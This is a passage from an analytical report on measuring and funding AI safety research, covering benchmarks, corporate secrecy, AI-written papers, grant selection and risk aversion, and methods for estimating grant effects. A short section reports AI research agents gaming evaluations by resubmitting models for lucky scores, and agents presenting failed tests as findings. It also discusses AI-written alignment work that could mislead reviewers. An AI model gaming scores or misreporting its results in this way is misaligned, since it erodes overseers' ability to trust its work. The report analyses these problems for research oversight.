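Later research found another way that scores can mislead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would raise a model's safety scores, and rejected any method that significantly reduced its scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents also had to keep the same model, which rules out the simplest kind of safetywashing. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never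 seen when they worked on three to five benchmarks at once, but not when they worked on only one. An overseer should therefore pay more attention to tests that a programme's researchers didn't know about.

Hidden tests can't detect a danger that nobody knows how to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one. A project that discovers such a failure has no score to report until someone builds a test, and that test will then make every existing model look worse. A proof about a simplified training procedure doesn't raise a benchmark score either.

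### Adoption, and what companies keep to themselves

Adoption by AI developers is the closest of these measures to the outcome, because most technical research can't make a model safer until the model's developer uses it. Geoffrey Irving, who leads research at Resolution, played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution calls this method today's primary alignment technique, and few safety ideas could score higher on a count of adoptions.

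Companies have a commercial reason to adopt safety research that makes models more helpful, since people prefer a more helpful product. Ren and colleagues found that two popular measures of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. An overseer who rewards adoption may therefore favour this kind of research over research that makes models safer but less useful.

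Adoption also comes too late to help much in measuring exploratory work. Resolution says that no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. It has an interest in saying this, because the claim supports its case for founding a larger organisation. If it is right, every one of those nonprofits scores zero on adoption, however good its ideas are. Resolution can expect to score zero in its own first years too.

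Outsiders mostly learn about adoption from the companies, which decide what to mention. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card, the document that describes the release and its safety testing, doesn't mention this. If a system card can omit something the company advertised, an overseer who searches system cards for a particular safety method could easily miss that a company uses it.

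Secrecy distorts counts of research too. Suppose a company's safety team produces 40 results a year. If it publishes half of them one year and a quarter the next, outsiders will see a fall from 20 to 10 and may conclude that the team has become less productive or taken on riskier research. But the company might have withheld more results because of competition, security or an embarrassing finding. Secrecy also distorts comparisons between programmes. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether its findings could help people do harm, so it will tend to look more productive than a company team that does the same amount of work but publishes less.

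Even when a company does publish, outsiders may be unable to check the result. In a study that came partly from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive if it holds up, but repeating it would require the unfinished model. The rest of the study is easier to check because it used models that anyone can download and the researchers released their code.

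A company's managers can see its unpublished work, so secrecy mostly misleads governments, outside funders and the public. An outside reviewer could count unpublished results confidentially, but would still have to judge their quality.

### When AI writes the papers

AI agents can now produce research reports so easily that a count of them may soon mean very little. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each team of five agents worked for up to 48 hours on one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Before testing each method, an agent had to write a short paper about it, with an abstract, a description and at least five references. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods.

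Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a team of agents cost at most $960 for each kind of failure. For that money it tested roughly 150 methods, at about $6 each. The human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours, so a single idea could cost $1,200. These figures leave out the computing used for training, but no human team could match the agents on papers per dollar, the measure that favoured the NIH's external grants.

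The 1,601 papers contain far fewer distinct ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own improved answers, which builds on earlier published work. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly during the experiment while the scores kept rising. Monitors flagged 39 methods for cheating, in most cases because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

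The agents did make real progress, however. For all ten kinds of failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The 28 human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents found better ones for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be more than 2.5 standard deviations above their true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

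Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, did much worse when it had no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade its work. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing.

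The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but gave up on them after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

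Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, had their own views on how to answer the questions. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, the two studies are fairly consistent, because agents can make fast progress when a good measure already exists, and exploratory research often has to begin without one.

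Peer review may not keep weak AI-written papers out of the count. If erratic reviewing gives each paper a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that developers can report the acceptances and omit the rejections. Automated reviewing isn't a safe substitute, since one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that experts later rejected.

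Experts could see that those papers were poor, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about AI-written research that looks convincing and is wrong. They argue that the most important judgements in alignment have no clear test and that people make them badly. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it will, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models, and decide how much it shows about the powerful one.

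Human researchers make mistakes about this too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to catch. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

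Judging a programme by how much evidence it produces is particularly misleading when its studies share mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all miss it because they share a false assumption, the overall chance is at least 5%, and a thousand more studies based on that assumption would not bring it below 5%.

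This is mostly an argument about future systems rather than a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them. Irving helped write the argument, yet Resolution is investing heavily in automation. It hopes to screen out false progress by checking theory and experiments against each other, but says it isn't confident that this will work in time.

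Bowkis and colleagues expect that, as agents take over more of the work, human researchers will judge it much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. They would then need a better measure than a count of papers. People who have worked on the same question could grade a random sample of the papers, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. That grading took days of expert time, so it could cover only a small fraction of what the agents write.

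## How funders and labs choose projects, and whether they avoid risk

A funder has to choose projects before they have produced anything to measure, so it relies on what applicants promise, what they have done before and what reviewers think of both. If those signals favour predictable work, a programme can stay cautious even when its overseer wants it to take risks.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

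The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

In the first application, applicants had 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. They also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.

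UK AISI assessed these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. A feasible proposal had clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, with a realistic timetable and budget. An innovative one went beyond incremental improvements. An actionable one had tangible outputs, and UK AISI's *How to apply* gave contributions to real-world applications or policy recommendations as examples. The team needed a suitable track record, although the fund also welcomed people new to the field.

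More than nine in ten rejections came at this first stage, which UK AISI planned to complete within a week of the deadline. Any bias against risk would therefore have mainly affected decisions based on about 1,200 words of text.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned to help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and about 59% of the shortlisted projects won funding. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the proposals they had helped to improve, which is sensible because people tend to think well of work they have contributed to.

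A sponsor could help an economist explain a bold idea to AI researchers, but could also encourage the economist to replace an open question with one the team is sure to answer. Outsiders would need to compare the first and final versions of proposals to know which happened more often.

The grant terms may also have affected what people proposed. UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and checks a final report to see whether they met all the agreed outcomes. Applicants who know this have a reason to promise only what they are confident they can deliver.

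UK AISI may not run a second round. When it announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. Some of the people who ran the first round had left in June to found Resolution, though this may be unrelated.

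UK AISI now refers applicants to its other schemes. One of them, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project and uses a similar two-stage process. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute asks for Challenge Fund research that would not happen without the money. The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this requirement.

### Two people and 12 days

At Coefficient Giving, a grant usually needs approval from only the investigator and one other person. In 2026, it shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. It wanted the people who knew most about a grant to make more of the decisions.

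The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the application deadline and a decision, but UK AISI announced the awards more than five months after the deadline. The comparison is a little unfair because UK AISI had to assess hundreds of applicants, most of whom it had probably never met.

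Requiring fewer approvals can help unusual projects. Suppose 90% of qualified reviewers would support a conventional project and 50% would support an unusual one. If two independent reviewers must approve, the conventional project has an 81% chance of approval and the unusual one 25%. If five must approve, the chances are 59% and 3%. Few panels require unanimity, but any rule that rewards agreement works against projects that divide opinion.

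The disadvantage is that two colleagues may share the same blind spots and find it easiest to trust people with established reputations. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI before he sought money for Resolution. People who choose projects this way may take large risks on ideas but rarely back unproven researchers. An unknown researcher with an equally strange idea might do better with a written application that a stranger has to read.

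Coefficient Giving also recruits founders through an initiative called Project Tailwind, and it thinks many suitable people now work at frontier AI companies. Recruiting this way can produce projects that an open call would miss, but it also makes selection hard to study, because there are no rejected applications for outsiders to compare with the funded projects. The funder says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

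### How companies choose

The AI Safety Fund gives some idea of what AI companies support outside their own organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the fund directly since its original manager, the Meridian Institute, decided to close in 2025. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's second group of 11 grantees was chosen from over 100 proposals and received more than $5 million.

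These grants came from calls for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and another team is comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. The forum plans to spend the rest of the fund on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. These projects may be very useful, but their narrow scope leaves little room for the kind of exploration that Resolution or the Alignment Project supports.

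Much less is known about how companies choose projects for their own safety teams. OpenAI says much of its internal alignment work goes into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. This describes the kind of project it prefers, but not who approves projects or how many ideas it rejects. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been more specific. It asks for early signs of progress within two weeks, but this rule covers only that team.

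OpenAI's preference need not reflect a fear of failure, because much of this work would be hard for independent researchers to do. OpenAI also says outside research should include work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models grew. But a company that leaves most such work to others will learn less from its own staff about whether those methods are about to fail.

### Which grants the NIH renews

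The best evidence on whether reviewers penalise risk comes from medicine. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) covers 103,164 funding periods for the NIH's main type of research grant between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete for a renewal at the end of each period, and about 45% of grants were renewed.

Because risk can mean several things, the study measured it in four ways, each based on the papers a grant had produced. The table compares renewal rates for grants in the bottom and top tenths of each scale with rates for those in between, after adjusting for factors such as the scientist's age, citations and previous funding.

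| Measure of risk | What made a grant score high | Least risky | Most risky | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | A paper that later researchers cited without citing the work it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that were new to the scientist | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
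| Standing out | Combinations of topics that similar grant-holders weren't studying | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost, so the NIH's reviewers may have been rewarding dependable work more than punishing bold work. The effect on scientists is much the same either way, because they compete for the same money.

The gaps also compound over a career. On the disruption measure, roughly 54% of the least risky grants were renewed, compared with 43% of the riskiest. If those rates applied each time, the least risky grants would have a 16% chance of winning three renewals in a row, and the riskiest 8%. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty shrinks at later renewals.

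The penalty seems to be larger for scientists with shorter track records. On most measures, it was larger for people on their first such grant and for those within ten years of finishing their training. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. If AI safety reviewers behave similarly, newcomers who take risks at a programme's request will face a larger penalty than established researchers would.

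Getting approval for a risk in advance did not seem to help. Scientists who moved into new topics still had lower renewal rates when they had proposed the move in their original NIH proposals and reviewers had approved it.

Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants whose papers used combinations of topics that were new to medicine as a whole were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. An idea can be novel without being especially risky. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but their idea was fairly easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it inflamed his stomach.

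A programme that scores proposals for innovation may therefore end up with many projects that are novel but unlikely to fail. An overseer who wants exploratory research should ask separately how likely each proposal is to fail.

It is harder to say whether the NIH penalises risk too much. Some risky projects are bad, and researchers tend to be overconfident about their own. But among the grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that risky projects had to be better to win renewal, since the two groups might have done equally well if reviewers had applied the same standard to both. One of the four measures, extreme outcomes, gave the opposite result after the economists allowed for how productive the first grant had been.

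Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are correlations. They had no access to unsuccessful applications, so they don't know which scientists asked for a renewal. They also inferred risk from published results, although in a revised abstract they define risk-taking as a choice made before the work begins. A cautious project that went badly could also have a wide gap between its best and worst papers. The sample excluded grants that produced no papers, so the real penalty may be larger.

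Franzoni and Veugelers give the example of the European Research Council, whose rejected early-career applicants cut back on highly novel work. This suggests that rejection itself affects what scientists choose to study. If the Council's reviewers reward novelty, as the NIH's seem to, these scientists may have wrongly concluded that novelty hurt their applications. Or the two funders' reviewers may want different things. Either way, a funder such as the Alignment Project, which turned down more than 740 projects, can make research more cautious through its rejections.

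### What a feasibility criterion might do

The NIH asks reviewers to score a proposal's significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. Reviewers judge feasibility mainly as part of the approach. The Alignment Project uses similar criteria. Both funders assess whether the work is new, whether the plan is realistic and whether the team can carry it out.

Criteria like these can favour safe projects even if every reviewer is fair. UK AISI's guidance gives no weights for its five criteria, so the scores below are illustrative. They rate the two projects from the running example on each criterion, on a scale of 1 to 5.

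| Criterion | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 5 | 2 |
| Innovation | 2 | 5 |
| Actionability | 5 | 3 |
| Team | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The safe project scores higher, although the risky one has two and a half times the expected value. The risky project loses points twice for its low chance of success, once under feasibility and again under actionability, because a project that will probably fail can't be relied on to produce tangible outputs. None of the five criteria directly measures how much a success would be worth. Without the feasibility score, the risky project would win by 16 points to 15.

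Adding scores together is part of the problem. Expected value multiplies a project's value by its chance of success, so a tenfold increase in value can make up for a very low chance. When scores on a five-point scale are added instead, a project can gain at most four points over another on any one criterion.

A feasibility criterion could avoid this if reviewers used it to judge only whether a team can do the work, not whether the team will get the answer it hopes for. Azoulay and Greenblatt separate scientific risk, which depends on how nature turns out to work, from execution risk, which depends on whether a team can carry out its plan. When companies raced to make insulin with engineered bacteria in the 1970s, the science was fairly well understood but the execution was difficult. Early cancer immunotherapy carried much more scientific risk.

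Beth Barnes's debate experiments at OpenAI were feasible in this narrower sense, since she could recruit debaters and run the debates whether or not the method worked. A reviewer who asked only whether the team could find out if the method worked would have scored the project highly, but one who expected a working method might have marked it down. UK AISI asks for clear "expected outcomes" as well as a practical plan, so its wording allows either reading.

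Nobody appears to have tested whether such a criterion makes AI safety funding more cautious. The Alignment Project did fund some ambitious work. For example, it funded LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to try to build a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This shows that the criteria don't exclude all ambitious projects, but not how many they screened out. UK AISI could find out more by asking reviewers to estimate separately how likely each project is to succeed and how valuable success would be, then checking which proposals were rejected mainly because they seemed unlikely to succeed.

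In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) thinks this kind of effect is common. He has spent almost four decades applying for grants and assessing them, mostly in Europe. In his experience, panels have no policy of rejecting risky work, but applicants learn to describe their outcomes confidently because applications that admit uncertainty score badly. His essay is an insider's opinion and doesn't measure the effect. He adds that language models can now write plausible work plans, so a polished plan is becoming weaker evidence that a team has thought carefully.

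Funders could also change how they combine reviewers' opinions. Suppose three reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, and give a risky one 9, 8 and 2. The safe one has the higher average, 7 to about 6.3. If the funder drops each proposal's lowest score, the risky one averages higher, 8.5 to 7. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest relying more on a reviewer's strong support and less on the average. A funder that did this would probably also back more bad projects, so the approach suits funders that can cancel projects early.

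Funders can also set money aside for risky proposals, as the NIH has done. In 2021, its special awards for high-risk work amounted to only 1.8% of the money for comparable grants, so most scientists still had to satisfy the ordinary panels.

### Who pays and who chooses

AI companies have a stake in what safety research finds about their products. When they fund that research, an overseer needs to know whether they can direct the money towards questions that suit them.

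OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project did not influence selection and only allowed the fund to support more projects that it had already vetted. The timing supports this, because UK AISI had chosen its research questions and closed applications months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the £27 million fund, enough for roughly 12 average-sized grants.

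The rules allowed funders to be more involved. UK AISI told applicants that each funder could score proposals by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had supported the fund from the beginning. UK AISI's announcement of the awards doesn't mention whether any funder scored proposals this way. Publishing that information would make OpenAI's assurance easier to check and show whether the same was true of the other companies.

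Companies can also influence a fund without taking part in its decisions. UK AISI tells recruits that its staff have priority access to leading AI models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. The Alignment Project also asks applicants, under its actionability criterion, to consider industry's needs. No evidence has emerged that either affected a decision. Still, a project that might show that a company's main safety method is hopeless has less obvious appeal to industry than one that would improve the method.

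The AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals may matter more than its review of applications, because even an impartial panel can't choose a project that no call invited. The Frontier Model Forum describes its review process as "rigorous" but doesn't name the reviewers or explain how they scored proposals. When the Meridian Institute ran the fund, it was at least an intermediary between the companies and the researchers.

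Personal connections raise a different problem. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and his organisation, LawZero, received one of the grants. LawZero may well have deserved it, since Bengio is among the best-known researchers in the field. But neither the announcement nor the guidance for applicants explains the board's role in selection, or whether members stepped aside when their organisations applied.

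People also move between the organisations that give money and those that receive it. Irving, for example, went from OpenAI to the government institute whose fund OpenAI later supported, and then to Resolution. These moves are not improper, and experience on both sides probably makes people better at the work. But in such a small field, the person deciding on a grant will often know the applicant and may hope to work with them one day.

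Müller observes that in specialised fields, the people best able to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicant. If stricter conflict-of-interest rules exclude them all, a funder has to use reviewers who know less about the subject and rely more on how well the proposal is presented. That would especially hurt exploratory projects, which are the hardest for a stranger to judge. Funders might do better to let an expert with a conflict answer technical questions, have someone else make the decision, and publish the connection.

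### Should funders use formal scores?

Some unsuccessful applicants complain that AI safety foundations decide mostly by instinct. They want each funder to publish its criteria, score applications against them and share the scores with applicants, as public agencies often do. They argue that without written scores, a grantmaker can favour familiar kinds of work or familiar people without noticing. This complaint comes mainly from people seeking money for policy and advocacy, where many grantmakers have less experience than in research.

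Grantmakers reply that if they published targets, applicants would aim at those instead of the real goal. An organisation that earned points for meeting politicians, for example, could arrange many useless meetings. Some grantmakers also think that nobody can estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work well enough for a formula to be useful, so careful overall judgement is the best available method. Some funds deliberately employ people who disagree about what makes a good grant, and don't want to make them use one set of criteria.

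These funders do use some numbers. Longview Philanthropy says it gives donors quantitative predictions about the grants it recommends. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, has averaged its managers' scores for each application on a scale from −5 to 5, though it apparently has not set out criteria for the scores.

Critics answer that a funder could overrule its own scores whenever it had a good reason, as long as it wrote the reason down. That deals with most of the worry about rigid formulas, but the criteria themselves could still favour low-risk work, as they might at UK AISI. A funder could end up avoiding risk with bad criteria or with none, but bad criteria would at least be visible, so somebody could notice and correct them.

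Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, so a long scoring form for each grant would be a heavy burden. A short record would take much less time. Before approving a grant, the investigator could write down the chance of success, what would count as success and by when, and any personal connection to the applicant. There is time for this even when a decision is made in 12 days, and it would make the two people who approved the grant less likely to misremember their expectations as lower than they were.

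## How to separate a programme's effect from the choice of whom to fund

Even a funder that writes down its expectations can't tell from its grantees' results alone whether it helped them or just chose well. Suppose the teams that a programme funds produce five results each over three years, and the teams it rejects produce three. The grants seem to have added two results per team. But if the funded teams would have produced four results anyway, the grants added only one. The rest of the gap exists because the funder chose better teams:

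Gap (5 − 3) = programme's effect on the funded teams (5 − 4) + selection effect (4 − 3)

An overseer can count the five and the three but can never observe the four, because those teams were funded. Every method of measuring a programme's effect estimates that missing number.

Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study that found that applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win European Research Council grants. Suppose the winners would have published two novel papers each without a grant, and the losers three. If each grant added one novel paper, both groups would end up with three, and the grants would seem to have had no effect.

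### Why new grantees can look like a decline

The same problem affects comparisons over time, because a programme that moves toward exploratory research often changes whom it funds. Suppose established grantees produce five results each, while newcomers from other fields produce three with a grant and two without. If newcomers become half the group, the average falls from five to four, even though the grant increased every newcomer's output.

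The table covers everyone involved when a programme gives five of its ten grants to newcomers. As before, we assume that an established team produces four results without a grant.

| Results | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten established teams | 50 (all funded) | 45 (five funded) |
| Five newcomer teams | 10 (none funded) | 15 (all funded) |
| Programme's own count | 50 | 40 |
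| All 15 teams | 60 | 60 |

The programme's count falls by a fifth, but the 15 teams together produce exactly as much as before.

The change looks even better if the newcomers' unfunded work has nothing to do with AI. An economist without a grant might write two papers on auctions, for example. If we count only safety results, the 15 teams produced 50 before the change and 60 after it. The field's safety output therefore rose by a fifth, even though the programme's own count fell by a fifth.

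Reporting established teams and newcomers separately would help, but the average for established teams can still rise just because the programme drops the weaker ones. Suppose half of the established teams had been producing six results each and the other half four. If the programme keeps only the better half, the average rises from five to six even though no team has improved. An overseer can avoid this error by following the same teams through the change, including those that lose their grants.

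### Applicants just above and below the line

When a funder ranks proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out, the last proposal funded and the first one rejected are probably almost equally good. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff therefore removes most of the selection effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Medical researchers use regression discontinuity too. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes a study of patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs. Guidelines typically recommended a scan with contrast dye if a blood test gave a reading above 500. To find out whether the scan affected the kidneys, researchers could therefore compare patients with readings just above and just below 500.

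*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used the method to study junior scientists who applied for a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005. It compared 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost. Before the decision, the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including earlier papers and citations.

Over the next ten years, the narrow losers who stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners who stayed. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

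A narrow loss also raised a scientist's chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points, so this doesn't mean that the NIH should reject more people. If the weaker scientists left, those who stayed would look better. To test this, the researchers removed winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had shrunk by the same share. The losers still did better, so departures probably don't explain the whole difference.

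An overseer should care about everyone the funder rejected, not just those who stayed. Suppose 80% of the funded applicants and 68% of the rejected applicants stayed, everyone who stayed published the same number of papers, and those who left published none. The two original groups would then have produced almost the same number of highly cited papers per person.

The rejected scientists also received a lot of other funding. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, but scientists who narrowly missed one received only $0.27 million less from the NIH in that time than the winners. The study therefore compares scientists who were funded immediately with many who were funded a little later.

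In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 and estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Replacement funding may also explain this small effect, as they suggest that scientists who are denied an NIH grant may turn to another funder.

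Rejected AI safety researchers may find it even easier to get funding elsewhere while funding for the field is growing so quickly. If a grant adds one result and 80% of rejected teams get an equally useful grant elsewhere, the funded teams will be only 0.2 results ahead per team, on average. That is a fair estimate of what one funder's choice changed for those teams, but it understates the effect of the research money itself, which is one result per grant.

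The method assumes that applicants can't control precisely which side of the line they fall on. This is plausible at the NIH because outside reviewers set the scores, and because Wang, Jones and Wang found no significant jump in the number of applicants at the line. It would be less plausible if staff adjusted the scores of applicants they liked.

The NIH's scores did not fully decide who won, so the researchers also had to allow for exceptions. The simplest way is to divide the jump in results at the funding line by the jump in the share of applicants funded. If crossing the line raises the average number of results by 0.8 and the share funded by 80 percentage points, the estimated effect of a grant is one additional result.

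Even a perfect study of this kind measures only the effect of grants near the funding cutoff. The top-ranked projects might have gained much more or less. A bold proposal that one reviewer loved and two hated may have finished far below the cutoff, where the method can't estimate a grant's effect.

### Drawing lots

A lottery removes the selection effect more reliably because chance decides who wins. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among proposals that had passed an initial review. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers from these draws for an average of 3.8 years.

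The winners published at 0.95 times the rate of the losers and were cited at 1.06 times the rate. But the study was too small to show whether the grants changed output. The plausible range for publications ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have cut output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The 7% increase at the NIH is well within that range. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, his health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

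A lottery needs a fair draw, and researchers must be able to track the losing applicants as well as the winners. Many funders would also worry about letting chance decide which good projects get funded. But Schweiger and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers can separate good proposals from flawed ones more easily than they can rank the best. They also report that the best rejected proposals score about as well on later bibliometric measures as the accepted ones. If so, drawing lots among proposals that reviewers consider nearly equal should reduce quality only slightly.

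The British Academy is running a much larger trial with £10,000 grants for the humanities and social sciences. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and a random draw then selects which of those proposals to fund. More than 2,000 applications have entered the draw, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. That is enough to detect fairly small effects, although we may learn little from £10,000 grants about the Alignment Project's grants, which average about £450,000.

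The Academy extended the trial partly because three years was too short to learn what grants of up to two years had produced, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. The lottery brought in a different mix of applicants, including more from ethnic minorities. Comparing the winners and losers of the same draw therefore avoids the selection effects that would arise from comparing grantees before and after the switch.

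The same caution applies to a lottery in a programme for high-risk research. RoRI's *Funding high-risk research* reports greater variance in the awardees' bibliometric outcomes, which a funder of exploratory work would hope to see. But novelty also became more closely linked with winning funding, so some of the variance may reflect who won rather than the effect of the money.

### Finding a twin for each grantee

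Most funders have never held a lottery, but many keep records of who applied. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) uses such records from the Swiss National Science Foundation to estimate what funded researchers would have published without their grants. The data cover 8,793 researchers and 20,476 applications from 2005 to 2019.

The study matched each funded researcher with an unsuccessful applicant in the same field and year who had similar average grades from reviewers and a similar chance of winning, judging by things like age, institution and earlier publications. The funded researchers published about one more article than their matches in each of the next three years. A separate statistical model gave a similar estimate, with an average researcher publishing 5.6 articles a year with a grant and 4.64 without.

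Matching works only if the records include everything that affected both the award and the later results. Suppose two applicants look identical on paper, but the panel has heard that one of them is about to solve a major problem. The panel will favour that applicant, and the grant will appear to have produced the solution. Heyard and Hottenrott reduced this danger by using reviewers' grades, which should reflect some of what the reviewers knew. But suitable matches were scarce. About a tenth of the comparison group were each used as a match more than 160 times, so the results depend heavily on a few unfunded people.

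The Swiss estimate is about three extra articles in three years, much more than the NIH estimate of one extra article in five years. One possible reason is that the Swiss foundation provides by far the largest share of outside research money at the country's universities, so rejected applicants have fewer alternatives. Another is that the matching did not remove all of the selection effect. The two studies can't show which reason matters more.

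Researchers can also compare how much funded and unfunded teams change. If funded teams went from three results to five while similar unfunded teams went from three to four, the estimated effect is one result. The Howard Hughes study compared the institute's investigators with early-career prizewinners in roughly this way. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants.

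Rejection can make that assumption false. In the European Research Council study, early-career winners pulled ahead of losers in novelty partly because the losers became more cautious after they were turned down. An overseer who credited the whole difference to the grants would count harm to the losers as a benefit to the winners. A lottery doesn't solve this, because its losers may react the same way.

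### Sixty funded finalists and 41 others

The obvious comparison group for the Alignment Project's 60 funded projects is the 41 finalists it turned down, because UK AISI thought their ideas were good enough to develop further. They are a much better match than the 700 or so applicants it rejected at the first stage.

The groups are still not identical, because reviewers chose the 60. If the moderation board ranked the projects, UK AISI could use its scores to find those near the funding cutoff. If OpenAI's contribution paid for the dozen or so lowest-ranked winners, UK AISI could compare them with the next dozen finalists. The comparison would be fair, but the groups would be very small.

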